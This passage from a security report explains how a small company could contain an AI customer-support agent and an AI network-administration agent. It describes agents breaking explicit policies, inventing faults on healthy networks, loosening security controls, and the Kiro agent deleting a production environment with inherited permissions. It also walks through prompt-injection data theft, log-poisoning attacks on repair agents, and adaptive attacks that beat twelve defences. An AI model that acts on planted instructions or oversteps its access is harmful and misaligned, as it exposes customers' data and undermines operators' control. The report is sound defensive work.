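Ordinary servers have timing effects too. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) describes running one program beside up to seven others that used memory heavily. The program slowed down when it ran as an ordinary process or under gVisor, partly because it and its neighbours had to wait for the same locks in the server's kernel. A Firecracker microVM took longer to start, but after that its neighbours had little effect on it. A slowdown that another program can measure could serve as one of Lampson's covert channels, though for the mail-order company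 the more practical danger is that the agent delays payroll.

### Stopping a looping agent from starving payroll

An agent that keeps repeating a failed action can do harm without leaking any data, for example by delaying a payroll run on the same machine. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 144 runs of a coding agent, which repeated the same test up to 56 times in a row. The agent used about 185 MB of memory between tool calls, but some tools needed 2 to 4 GB for a second or two.

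Such short peaks make a memory limit hard to set. If the limit is as high as the peak, more than 90% of the allocated memory goes to waste. If it is near the average, the kernel kills the agent during a peak, and the agent loses its conversation. A soft limit slows programs down without killing them, but it slows the harness along with the tool that caused the problem. Zheng and colleagues propose separate control groups for individual tool calls. A tool that used too much memory could then fail without stopping the harness.

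The support agent's narrow tools need much less memory than a coding agent's, so fixed limits should be enough. Suppose the server has 32 GB of memory, payroll needs up to 16 GB at the end of the month, and the hypervisor and its tools need 4 GB. The remaining 12 GB has room for three agent machines with 4 GB each, and a fourth ticket should wait in a queue. *TenonAgent* (2026) reports that on servers with 8 to 16 GB, agents in microVMs that started without a check for available memory succeeded in only 20% to 70% of attempts, because memory ran out.

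The virtual machine also needs a fixed share of the processor and the disk. Nagashima warns that virtual disks which grow on demand can fill the server's storage. An agent stuck in a loop could fill it with logs overnight, so the company should reserve the disk's full size in advance. If payroll uses the same database server as the orders, the lookup program also needs a limit, perhaps 30 lookups a minute in total and ten per ticket.

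Loops cost money too, because the harness sends the whole conversation to the model again at each step. Suppose the first request has 3,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000. After *n* steps, the company has paid for

*3,000n + 500n(n − 1)* tokens.

Ten steps use 75,000 tokens, but 100 steps use 5.25 million, or 70 times as many. The harness can stop the agent after ten steps, but a spending cap at the provider is more reliable because a fault in the harness can't remove it. Nagashima notes that a budget alert doesn't stop spending, and that the agent's credentials must not allow it to raise its own cap. Benkovich and Valkov list an enforced spending cap as unfinished work in Agyn.

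An attacker can exploit these limits by sending hundreds of long emails to use up the day's budget. A limit per sender helps a little, but the attacker can create new email addresses for free. The company could reserve half the budget for addresses that already appear in its order records, and have employees answer emails from other addresses once the other half runs out.

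## How can an agent be kept from misusing the access it needs?

The support agent needs to read customers' orders to do its job, so a firewall, a virtual machine and a spending cap all leave that access in place. Preventing its misuse starts with identifying who sent each request, because the orders server can't otherwise apply a rule about who may read an order.

### Borrowed and separate identities

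Suppose the company gives the agent the login of Maria, who works in support. The agent can then do anything Maria can, including issuing refunds. The log records both her lookups and the agent's under her name. If the IT staff suspend the account after an incident, Maria has to stop work too.

Giving the agent its own account avoids those problems. The company can limit the account to reading orders and can see in the log which lookups came from the agent. But the account has to cover every customer who might write in, so the agent can read all of their orders even when it is answering only one of them.

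A third option is to give the agent its own identity and have it also pass on the identity of whoever made the request. The server then allows only what both of them may do. If Maria asks about an order, the agent can read it but can't refund it, even though she could. If a customer asks, the agent can read only that customer's orders. OpenAI recommends keeping the two identities separate in this way and recording whom the agent is acting for. In Agyn, the platform that Benkovich and Valkov describe, each running copy of an agent serves one user and one task.

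This is harder with customers, who have no account on the company's network. The only evidence of who they are may be the sender's address, which an attacker can fake. Costa, Köpf and colleagues point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) that mail servers can authenticate senders' addresses using a policy called DMARC. The company should treat any message that fails this check as coming from a stranger. The check doesn't help if someone has broken into the customer's mailbox.

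### One lookup, from token to log entry

With the task tokens and short-lived credentials that OpenAI recommends, a question about order 48213 could go as follows:

1. The email arrives and the ticketing system opens ticket 9071. A token service, which runs outside the agent's machine, issues a task token. The token names the agent, its virtual machine, the customer's verified address and the purpose, which is to answer an order enquiry.
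2. The harness presents the token and proves that it is running on the named machine. In exchange, the service gives it a credential that works only with the lookup program, only for reading that customer's orders, and only for ten minutes.
3. The harness sends the credential and the order number to the lookup program. The program checks the service's digital signature, the expiry time and the permitted action, and confirms that order 48213 belongs to the named customer. It then queries the database with its own password.
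4. The program returns the order and writes a log entry on its own server, where the agent can't change it.

The entry might contain these fields, which follow OpenAI's list of the minimum to collect:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requester | The customer's verified address |
| Agent | Support agent, on its virtual machine |
| Task | Ticket 9071, order enquiry |
| Action | Read order 48213 |
| Decision | Allowed because the customer owns the order; no approval required |
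| Result | One order returned at 14:02 |

The entry leaves out the contents of the order, since a log full of customers' addresses would be worth stealing.

An agent can be given a credential that covers only one customer's orders and expires within ten minutes. This limits the harm if the credential is stolen, whereas a stolen database password would expose the orders of all 50,000 customers until somebody changed it.

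An IT team of two may not want to run a token service. The simpler lookup program described earlier accepts an email's identifier instead of a token. But an attacker who controlled the agent could go through old emails in the mailbox and request each sender's orders. The program could prevent most of this by accepting only emails that belong to open tickets. With 30 tickets open, the attacker could then get the orders of 30 customers, rather than of everyone who has ever written in.

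### Credential proxies and confused deputies

A credential proxy is a program that holds a password and adds it to the agent's requests on their way to a server. The agent never has the password, so an attacker can't use a malicious email to trick the agent into revealing it, as NVIDIA's red team did with agents that could read passwords. The lookup program is a credential proxy with one narrow job, but other proxies forward almost any request to a mailbox or ticketing system.

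A general proxy creates its own problem because it adds the password whatever the reason for the request. If a hidden instruction makes the agent search the company's mailbox for password-reset messages, the proxy supplies the mailbox password and the mail server returns the messages. The proxy has then become a confused deputy, like the agent, and neither has checked whether the attacker has any right to the mail.

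The proxy therefore has to check more than which machine sent the request. It could offer only a few operations, such as fetching the message for a particular ticket, and require the task's credential each time. It also needs protection, because an attacker who took it over would get every password it holds.

Standards for agent identity are still at an early stage. OpenAI's August 2026 guide lists efforts to adapt existing frameworks, including NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative and *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman and others. The draft was submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, but it is a proposal from individuals, not an IETF standard. A supplier that advertises "standard" agent identity today probably means older standards for certificates and tokens, which are usable but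 weren't designed for agents.

### A valid credential and a wrong request

Suppose the company makes two changes to save staff time. The agent can now search all orders by surname, which helps customers who write from a second email address. It can also send replies itself, through the ticketing system, to any address. A customer then emails the agent, telling it to find other people's orders and send them to an outside address. The agent does so, using the access the company gave it.

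| Existing control | What it does about the attack |
|---|---|
| Internal firewall | Allows it, because the agent's machine contacts only the orders server and the ticketing system |
| Outbound proxy | Passes the usual traffic to the model provider; the ticketing system sends the stolen data |
| Virtual machine | Nothing, because no program tries to break out |
| Credential proxy | Adds the password as usual |
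| Short-lived credential | Allows it if the scope is "search orders" |
| Limit of ten lookups per ticket | Reduces the theft, but one common surname may return dozens of orders |
| Log | Records the theft for someone to find later |

Tran and colleagues trace this weakness to access control, which usually identifies a program and gives it fixed permissions, with little information about the purpose of a request or where the data will go next.

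Two of the company's earlier controls would have stopped the attack. The lookup program used to return only the sender's own orders, and the reply used to go only to the address on the order. The company gave up both for convenience. The remedies below are meant to keep some of that convenience while preventing the theft.

### Removing one of three capabilities

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally all at once. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it out. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which people had found this kind of flaw, and notes that the vendors usually fixed it by blocking the route by which data could leave. This can be hard because even a link can carry data. If a draft reply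 contained a link with the details of an order encoded in its address, an employee who clicked it would send those details to the attacker.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the three properties in one session. If it needs all three, a person must supervise it or another reliable check must be in place. Meta defines the third property more broadly than Willison does, to include changing data as well as sending it.

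Suppose the mail-order company gets 200 emails a day, 140 of them about particular orders. It could remove any one of the properties, at a cost:

| Property removed | How | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Customers choose a question from a menu and enter an order number | Every question that isn't on the menu |
| Private data | The agent answers only general questions, from published policies | Help with the 140 emails about orders |
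| Outside communication | The agent writes drafts and an employee sends them | Staff time on all 200 emails |

If customers used a menu, ordinary software could probably answer them without an agent.

Meta would also let an agent send messages on its own if they went only to trusted recipients. This doesn't work well for a shop, because anyone can become a customer. An attacker could place one cheap order, ask the agent for other people's orders, and receive them at a registered address.

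In the company's original design, the agent saved drafts for a human to review. Saving a draft changes the ticketing system, so the agent still has all three properties under Meta's broad definition. The design is acceptable because a human reviews the drafts.

An agent can also have different properties at different times. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web first, then loses its ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. The support agent could work in two sessions. The first would read the email without access to orders and pass on only an order number and a type of question. The second would look up the order without reading the email.

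Neither Willison nor Meta reports a test, so there are no figures to compare for how often attacks succeed or for lost tasks. The reasoning is convincing for data theft, since stolen data is no use to an attacker if it can't get out. Meta says that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers, and that a design can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it.

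### Labels that follow the data

Splitting one routine into two sessions is manageable, but an agent with many tools would need a different split for every task. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, automates the split. It uses information-flow control, which labels data and updates the labels whenever a program combines the data.

An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. If the agent combines *x* and *y* to produce *z*, then

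*z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted*

*readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)*

where ∩ means the people on both lists. One customer's order might have that customer and the support team as its readers, while another order has a different customer and the support team. Only the support team may read a summary of both.

FIDES checks each tool call against these labels before the call runs. One policy allows a consequential action only if trusted data alone led to it. Another allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is on that data's list of readers. A company can require either or both policies for each tool.

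The model that plans the work would lose its trusted status as soon as it read a customer's email. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and giving the planning model only the variable's name. If the planner needs something from the text, it can ask a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The attack on the support agent would then go like this:

1. The agent fetches the malicious email. FIDES labels the body untrusted and hides it in a variable.
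2. The planner asks the quarantined model for the order number and the type of question. FIDES can force the answer into a fixed format, so the attacker's instruction doesn't get through.
3. The planner looks up the order, which arrives with its list of readers.
4. The quarantined model writes a reply from the email and the order. It may follow the attacker's instruction, but it can't search for more orders or send anything.
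5. FIDES checks the reply before sending it. The attacker's outside address isn't on the list of readers, so FIDES blocks the message.

The fixed format keeps answers too short to carry a useful instruction. A yes or no is one bit, and a five-digit order number is about 17 bits. An order number could still identify someone else's order, so the check on readers is still necessary.

### How well FIDES worked

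Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack messaging settings. They paired each task with every attacker goal in the same setting, using GPT-4o as the model and one fixed style of attack. The attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic agent without label checks and never against FIDES with its checks.

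The zero depends on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three against FIDES, but the researchers removed them after inspection. Across the agents they tested, they discounted attempts the policy had blocked, actions it permitted, and attacks that changed only the wording of an answer. Changed wording could still hurt a shop, for example if a reply promised an attacker a free replacement.

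The researchers also knew where the attacks would be when they labeled the fields, and marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The mail-order company would have to work out for itself which fields to distrust, and might wrongly trust the "delivery notes" that customers type at the checkout.

The checks were expensive in lost tasks, even when nobody was attacking. This table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o:

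| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average of the four | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Hiding text in variables let FIDES complete some of the tasks that simple label checks had blocked, but its completion rate was still 34 percentage points below the unprotected agent's. Using a better model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

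Many of the failures were by design. Several banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is meant to prevent. The support agent faces this problem all the time, because a customer's request for a new delivery address is untrusted text. With FIDES, the agent can safely tell that customer where a parcel is, but a person would have to approve the change of address.

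FIDES also doesn't stop every leak. If the agent sends a message only when a certain customer has an open order, the recipient learns from its arrival that the order exists. Costa and colleagues accept such indirect leaks because preventing them would block too much legitimate work. They also left the fixed answer formats out of their tests, so the results don't show how well those formats work.

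### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates planning from untrusted data more strictly than FIDES does. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe it as a planner that writes code, with untrusted results hidden in variables. CaMeL's plan can't depend on anything the tools return, whereas the planner in FIDES can choose to read a variable, though it then loses its trusted status and with it some of its permitted actions.

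For the support agent, the plan might be to read the email, extract an order number, look up the order, write a reply and send it to the customer. Because the plan is fixed before the agent reads the email, the malicious email can't add a step that searches by surname or contacts an outside address. It could still lead the quarantined model to extract the wrong order number. With only a fixed plan, the agent would then send one customer's order details to another, so CaMeL also needs the label checks that it shares with FIDES.

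The same fixed plan would work poorly for an email in which a customer asks where one parcel is, cancels a second and complains about a third. The company could write several plans for common questions and send everything else to an employee.

Kolluri and colleagues report a loss of up to 30% of completed tasks on AgentDojo for FIDES and CaMeL together, with no separate figure for CaMeL. Both designs assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, so they would not protect against a malicious tool description or an honest mistake by the planner.

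### Rules about who may learn what

Reader lists say who may have a piece of data but not why. The theory of contextual integrity, introduced earlier with the sidecar that could enforce it, adds the circumstances. A rule for the shop would cover all five of the theory's parameters:

| Parameter | Permitted flow | The attack |
|---|---|---|
| Person the data is about | The customer who wrote | Other customers |
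| Sender | Support agent | Support agent |
| Recipient | The same customer | An outside address |
| Type of information | Order status and delivery details | Whole order records |
| Terms | In answer to that customer's own question | At a stranger's request |

The attack fails on four of the five parameters, so even a crude rule would catch it. A harder case is a customer's husband asking when her parcel will arrive. Somebody has to decide what the norm is. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) mentions researchers who derived norms from legislation and others who surveyed people about what they considered appropriate. A small company would more likely ask the head of the support team.

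Writing a rule into an agent's instructions isn't enough to keep it from misusing its access. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) tested agents that had legitimate access to data but could misuse it in a tool call. Across five model configurations, the agents broke an explicit policy in 40 of 90 restricted sessions (44%). The tests used synthetic cases and varied the pressure on the agent, so this rate isn't an estimate for ordinary work. The researchers also built a monitor outside the model that checks the purpose, the destination and each field of data before a tool runs.

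*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a similar gate. A company marks certain fields of a tool call as protected, and untrusted text can fill them only through a narrow, checked route. For the shop, the reply's recipient would be a protected field that accepts only the address on the order record, while the body could contain ordinary text. The gate also checks that the task authorises both the call and its exact effect.

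Santos-Grueiro's gate let through no unauthorised field, effect or call in 400 test runs with a coding agent. The agent safely completed its task in 231 runs (58%). Some of the other 169 may have failed for reasons unrelated to the gate.

### When a person has to approve

The operator can require a person's approval for certain actions, using rules that the agent can't change. In Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor, for example, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot Chat reads data without asking but needs the user's approval for other tool calls, according to Kolluri and colleagues.

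People who get too many approval requests start approving them out of habit, so Kolluri and colleagues measured how many approvals an agent needs and how many tasks it can finish without any. They compared four agents on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's o3-mini model. One of the four, Prudentia, is their extension of FIDES. Prudentia gives the planner the policies so that it can avoid breaking them.

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks finished without approval |
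|---|---|---|
| Basic, with approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

The approval counts are totals for the tasks each agent completed, averaged over five runs. The label checks look much better on these counts than on the earlier figures for lost tasks, because the fair comparison is with an agent that keeps asking permission. Prudentia also lets a user approve a piece of data instead of each action based on it, so a single endorsement of an email containing ten jobs can replace ten tool-call approvals. But an employee who endorses a customer's email has to see all of it, including any white text on a white background.

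In a second test, on the WASP benchmark of simulated web pages, attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. Prudentia stopped all of the attacks and needed no approvals. However, the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text, whereas a support agent needs information from the email.

These figures assume that reviewers always decide correctly. Kolluri and colleagues didn't measure how often a real reviewer would catch a malicious request, and they left the design of the approval screen to future work. An attacker might also be able to influence what the reviewer reads. OpenAI advises showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination instead of just the name of a familiar service. For the support agent, "Send 20 customers' orders to an address not on any of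 them" would be much harder to approve by mistake than "Send reply".

If an employee spends a minute on each draft, reviewing 200 drafts a day takes over three hours. If the agent could send the replies that pass every rule, and only 20 a day failed a rule, the employee would spend 20 minutes on approvals and probably give each one more attention. Label checks can replace a reviewer's protection against attacks, but they don't detect when the agent has misread a question. While such mistakes are common, an employee should continue to read every reply.

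### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Many companies rely on filters or special prompts instead, because these are easier to install than the measures described above. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve such defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attackers used automated methods that repeatedly tried an attack, scored the result and improved the wording. Over 500 people also tried to break the defences in a public competition.

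| Kind of defence | Names | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Special prompts | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% for both |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model to resist | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% for all three |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks the attacker doesn't know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
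| | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |

Several of these defences had appeared to stop almost all fixed attacks. On AgentDojo, the reported attack success rate was 2% against MetaSecAlign and as low as 1% against the two special prompts. In a subset of the tests, the human participants together succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues didn't use the same benchmarks throughout, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, so they are less relevant to an agent with access to a mailbox.

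A 95% attack success rate doesn't mean that 95 of 100 malicious emails would work, because the attackers had plenty of computing power and many attempts. Against the filters, they also received the filter's confidence score, whereas someone who emails the shop gets only a reply, or nothing. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. Willison is harsher about products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security.

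The results apply directly to any control that depends on a model recognising malicious text. They are also a good reason to doubt a "guardian agent" that reviews another agent's requests, because Nasr and colleagues found that models used as judges can be manipulated too.

These results don't apply directly to FIDES, CaMeL, the Rule of Two, contextual rules enforced by ordinary code, or human approval, because none of these was among the twelve defenses tested. A cleverly worded email can fool the quarantined model in FIDES, but it can't add a name to an order's list of readers. This protection comes from the logic of the check, so it doesn't depend on how many attacks someone has tried.

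That doesn't show that a real installation would hold. FIDES faced a single fixed attack on AgentDojo, which is the sort of test that Nasr and colleagues criticise. An adaptive attacker would probably leave the label check alone and look for weaknesses around it:

- A field that the company has wrongly marked as trusted, such as delivery notes.
- A harmful action that the policy allows, such as promising a refund in a reply.
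- A tired reviewer, or an approval screen that hides the recipient.
- A bug in the software that attaches or checks the labels.

It is still unclear from the 2026 evidence how serious these weaknesses are. Prudentia repeats the FIDES approach on newer models, but most of its designers also worked on FIDES. Santos-Grueiro's results come from outside that group and support the general idea of a fixed check before each action, though he was testing his own design. In a more informative test, an independent team would attack a working installation for several weeks while real staff handled the approvals.

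## What changes when agents administer the network itself?

The support agent can't change the firewall rules, the lookup program or the label checks that restrict it. An agent that runs the network may be able to change such controls. Suppose the mail-order company's two IT staff set up a second agent that reads alerts from the firewalls, switches and servers, looks for the cause, and changes switch and firewall settings to fix the problem.

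An agent that administers the network needs access to the management plane, such as a firewall's administration page or a switch's remote login. Anyone who can log in there can change the rules that control ordinary traffic.

Suppose one firewall rule keeps the network agent's machine from reaching payroll. If the agent has an administrator's account on the firewall, it can change that rule, perhaps just to get a diagnostic test through. That breaks Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the checking mechanism. The company should therefore work out the agent's effective blast radius as if the agent had already changed every setting its account allows.

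An agent might loosen a security control to do its job well. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. They advise organisations never to give agents broad access to critical systems, which surely include firewalls.

Mistakes are also harder to repair. If the support agent writes a bad draft, the network still works and an employee can correct it. But a bad firewall rule may block the connection that the IT staff would use to remove it. If the rule also cut off the internet, the agent couldn't remove it either, because its model runs on the provider's computers.

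### What these agents do, and how accurately

Some products only advise administrators. In *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data*, Schneier mentions a Cisco interface that administrators can ask about system performance, and says that some tools suggest scripts while others apply fixes automatically. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (2025) lists systems at large operators, including one that helps Alibaba Cloud's staff find faulty devices and another that supports on-call staff at ByteDance.

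The same paper reports tests on 150 faults in emulated networks, which run real networking software on virtual equipment. The agents had diagnostic tools but no description of the problem.

| Model | Detected a fault | Found the faulty device | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 69% | 55% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS:20B, run locally | 19% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

Agents do much better when somebody describes the fault accurately. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) gave three agents written trouble tickets. With accurate tickets, the agents averaged 0.93 out of 1 on a score that mostly reflects whether the diagnosis was right. Tickets that blamed the wrong device hardly affected them.

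The agents had more trouble when nothing was wrong. In 72 scenarios, the ticket reported a fault on a healthy network. In 17% of the runs that produced an answer, the agents agreed that there was a fault. That share rose to 47% when the ticket was vague and named no devices or addresses. The agents usually disproved the reported symptom, but then kept looking until they found something harmless to blame.

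A small office probably gets many false alarms. If 15 a week reached the network agent, it would diagnose two or three faults that don't exist at the lower rate and about seven at the higher one. Each misdiagnosis could lead to an unnecessary change to a working firewall.

Agents also make mistakes when they know what the network should do. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 480 configuration tasks on emulated routers and let them inspect the network, change it and check the results. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, passed 85% of the tasks. It met 96% of the test conditions on average, so its failures were often nearly right, but a nearly right configuration can still cut off an office. Passing doesn't guarantee that a configuration is safe either, because the tests checked for unwanted effects only where the task explicitly prohibited them.

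Smaller Qwen3 models, which an organisation could run itself, passed only 5% to 42% of the tasks. This is a problem for a company that would prefer not to send a map of its network to a model provider.

Harder tasks can also make agents behave erratically. *NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) found that four agents could solve basic tasks, but on expert tasks they either repeated commands that did nothing or ruined settings that were already partly right.

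There is less evidence about firewall rules, which matter most here. *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT wrote fully working routing configurations and that Mistral's LeChat left gaps. It leaves firewalls, switches and access lists to future work. Newer models may do better than those in any of these studies, but real networks have undocumented exceptions that test networks lack.

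### Outages with and without AI

A configuration error can do enormous damage even when no AI is involved. Tseng and colleagues describe a 2021 misconfiguration that disrupted Meta's services worldwide for six hours. The error was in BGP, the protocol that networks use to exchange routes. Routers pass on BGP changes automatically, so a mistake can spread much faster than staff can correct it.

An AI agent was involved in a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025, although Amazon blames misconfigured access controls rather than the agent. The Decoder summarises a *Financial Times* report that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment." Both accounts could be partly right, since the agent may have taken a destructive step that better access controls would have blocked. According to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage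 tied to AI coding assistant's mistake* (2026), Kiro normally needs two people's approval, but it had inherited elevated permissions from its operator. Amazon's statement in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards.

Review is weaker if the reviewer also relies on an agent. Fortune (2026) reports on a series of outages at Amazon's shopping site. Amazon says that only one involved AI tools, and that it happened when an engineer followed wrong advice an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. The mail-order company's reviewer could make the same mistake if the network agent both proposes a change and explains why it is safe.

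### Misleading text in logs and alerts

Anyone on the internet can write to some of the logs that the network agent reads. If an attacker without an account tries to log in to the company's website, the server may record the username they entered, which could be a whole sentence.

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) showed how well this works against agents that diagnose and repair IT systems. "AIOps" is the industry term for using AI in IT operations. The researchers' attack program explored the public side of an application and sent it faulty requests containing text that would appear in the error logs. The text gave a plausible explanation of the fault and recommended a harmful repair, such as returning to an old software version with a known flaw. The errors also triggered an alert, which started the agent.

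The experiment covered every combination of three applications, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs, with five runs of each. The agent chose the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 runs. Ten standard prompt injections all failed against the set-up that had been easiest to attack. The successful text offered what looked like the solution to the agent's task, rather than ordering the agent to abandon it.

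Human review may not catch this. Pasquini and colleagues noticed that agents often added accurate details of their own to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the server software. The researchers didn't test human reviewers, but those details would make the repair look better researched than it was.

Later tests show large differences between models. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in cloud logs and gave eight models tools for investigating and fixing problems. The test software intercepted the commands before they could do harm. Llama 3.3 70B tried to run the planted command in 86% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When the instructions said not to carry out fixes, Llama's rate fell to 30%, and every other model's was below 2%.

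Resisting the planted command didn't make a model safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still tried some other dangerous command in 19% of trials. Llama tried dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, so it would be a poor choice for this job even without an attacker.

Planted text can also mislead people through an agent that only writes reports. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) had GPT-4o-mini summarise security logs. Text that imitated the end of a log entry and an official verdict distorted 96% of the summaries, often by hiding or playing down the attack. Restricting the model to fixed templates reduced that share to 38%. They tested only one small model, but IT staff who read summaries instead of logs should expect the summaries to omit some attacks.

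Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence that removes text that outsiders can write into the logs. Before the agent goes into service, a tool sends a marker through every input it can find and records where the marker appears in the logs. From then on, the tool replaces the text in those places with labels such as "username 12". A repeated username always gets the same label, so the agent can still detect 300 failed logins to one account.

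With this defence in place, none of the repeated attacks succeeded, and the researchers report no loss of normal performance. The defence doesn't have to recognise malicious text, which is a big advantage over a filter. However, it covers only the places the tool found, so staff would need to rerun the tool after software updates. It also can't clean a trouble ticket, because the agent needs what the employee wrote.

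### One firewall change, step by step

The network agent can propose changes without holding the passwords needed to make them. The company can give those passwords to a separate change program, which the agent can't alter. The program enforces a short list of fixed requirements:

- The administrator's computer can log in to every server, switch and firewall.
- The support agent's machine can reach only the destinations in its rule table.
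- Neither agent's machine can reach the management plane.
- No proposal can turn off logging or change this list.

Suppose a laptop in accounts keeps trying to log in to the company's three servers, each of which now has a host firewall.

1. The agent proposes that all three host firewalls block remote login from the whole office network. This would stop the laptop, but it would also lock out the administrator's computer.
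2. The change program applies the proposal to a copy of the current settings, finds that it breaks the first requirement, and refuses it. The agent revises the proposal to exempt the administrator's computer, and the new version passes.
3. An IT employee reads the exact rules, not just the agent's summary, and approves them.
4. The program saves the old rules on the ticketing server, starts a ten-minute timer there, and installs the new rules on that server only. The timer has to run on the server itself, because the new rules might cut it off from the change program.
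5. The employee opens a new remote login from the administrator's computer and checks that the ticketing system works. A login that was already open proves little, because firewalls often let existing connections continue.
6. If the employee confirms the change, the server keeps the new rules. If ten minutes pass without confirmation, it restores the old ones.
7. The program repeats the process on the other two servers, one at a time.

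Some switches and firewalls have such a timer built in. On others, staff can schedule a restart and leave the new settings unsaved, so that the restart brings back the old ones. In either case, the agent must not be able to confirm its own change. Because the agent has no administrator permissions and can't use an employee's, it can't skip the approval the way Kiro reportedly did.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similarly controlled system for cloud engineering. Every test run ended in a verified deployment or a logged failure after a limited number of retries.

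The timer restores settings but can't undo everything that happened in the meantime. If a bad rule exposes the orders database for ten minutes, an attacker could copy it in that time, so the check has to come before the change.

### What a configuration checker can prove

A short script can check three host firewalls. In a larger network, the effect of one rule may depend on settings in a dozen other devices, so a configuration checker is more reliable. Batfish, an open-source example, reads the devices' configuration files and builds a model of how the network would forward traffic.

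Batfish can then check every packet the model covers to determine, for example, whether any traffic from the support agent's machine could reach payroll. A manual test tries only a few connections. If Batfish finds no path, the configurations as modelled don't allow one. If it finds a path, it can give an example of traffic that would get through. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* describes plans to let agents check repairs with Batfish but doesn't yet report any results.

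The proof applies only to Batfish's model of the network, which may be wrong if Batfish misinterprets a command, doesn't support a particular firewall, or never receives one device's configuration file. These files also don't show a broken cable or a fault in a switch's software.

A checker can't test a requirement that nobody has given it. Suppose the backup machine logs in to each server at 2 a.m. to copy files, and the IT staff forgot to list this. The new rules would block the backup but still pass the check and the employee's ten-minute test, and the staff might not find out until they needed the backup.

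The order of commands can matter too. Twabi and colleagues describe a routing configuration that works when an agent first applies it. If the agent applies the same commands again, the router briefly stops exchanging routes on all its connections after one command, until the next command restores one connection. The final configuration is correct, so checking only that would miss the interruption.

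The checker also does not determine whether the repair addresses the cause. Blocking the accounts laptop protects the servers, but the laptop may still be infected.

### A separate path for repairs

If a bad change gets through and the timer fails, the IT staff need another way to reach the equipment. A separate management path, which is a small network that carries only configuration traffic, would give them one. The company could run cables from an eight-port switch to the management ports on its two firewalls, main switch and three servers. The other two ports would connect a dedicated laptop and a small computer that runs the change program. The staff would then turn off administrative access from the ordinary network.

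At assumed prices, the switch costs $100, the laptop $800, the small computer $500 and the cables $100. With two days of work at the start and one day a year afterwards, the total is $4,000 over three years, compared with $176,000 for a complete second network.

The path is also easier to keep separate than a network for the support agent, because answering customers doesn't require a firewall's administration page. Once it is separate, an attacker on the accounts laptop or the support agent's machine could no longer try passwords on the firewall.

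The path must not depend on the systems it is meant to repair. If the dedicated laptop checks its user's password with the company's directory, its user can't log in when the directory is unreachable. The laptop therefore needs a local account, and the staff should keep the device passwords somewhere they can read them during an outage. They should also use the path for a routine change every few months, so that they are more likely to find a fault such as a dead cable before an emergency.

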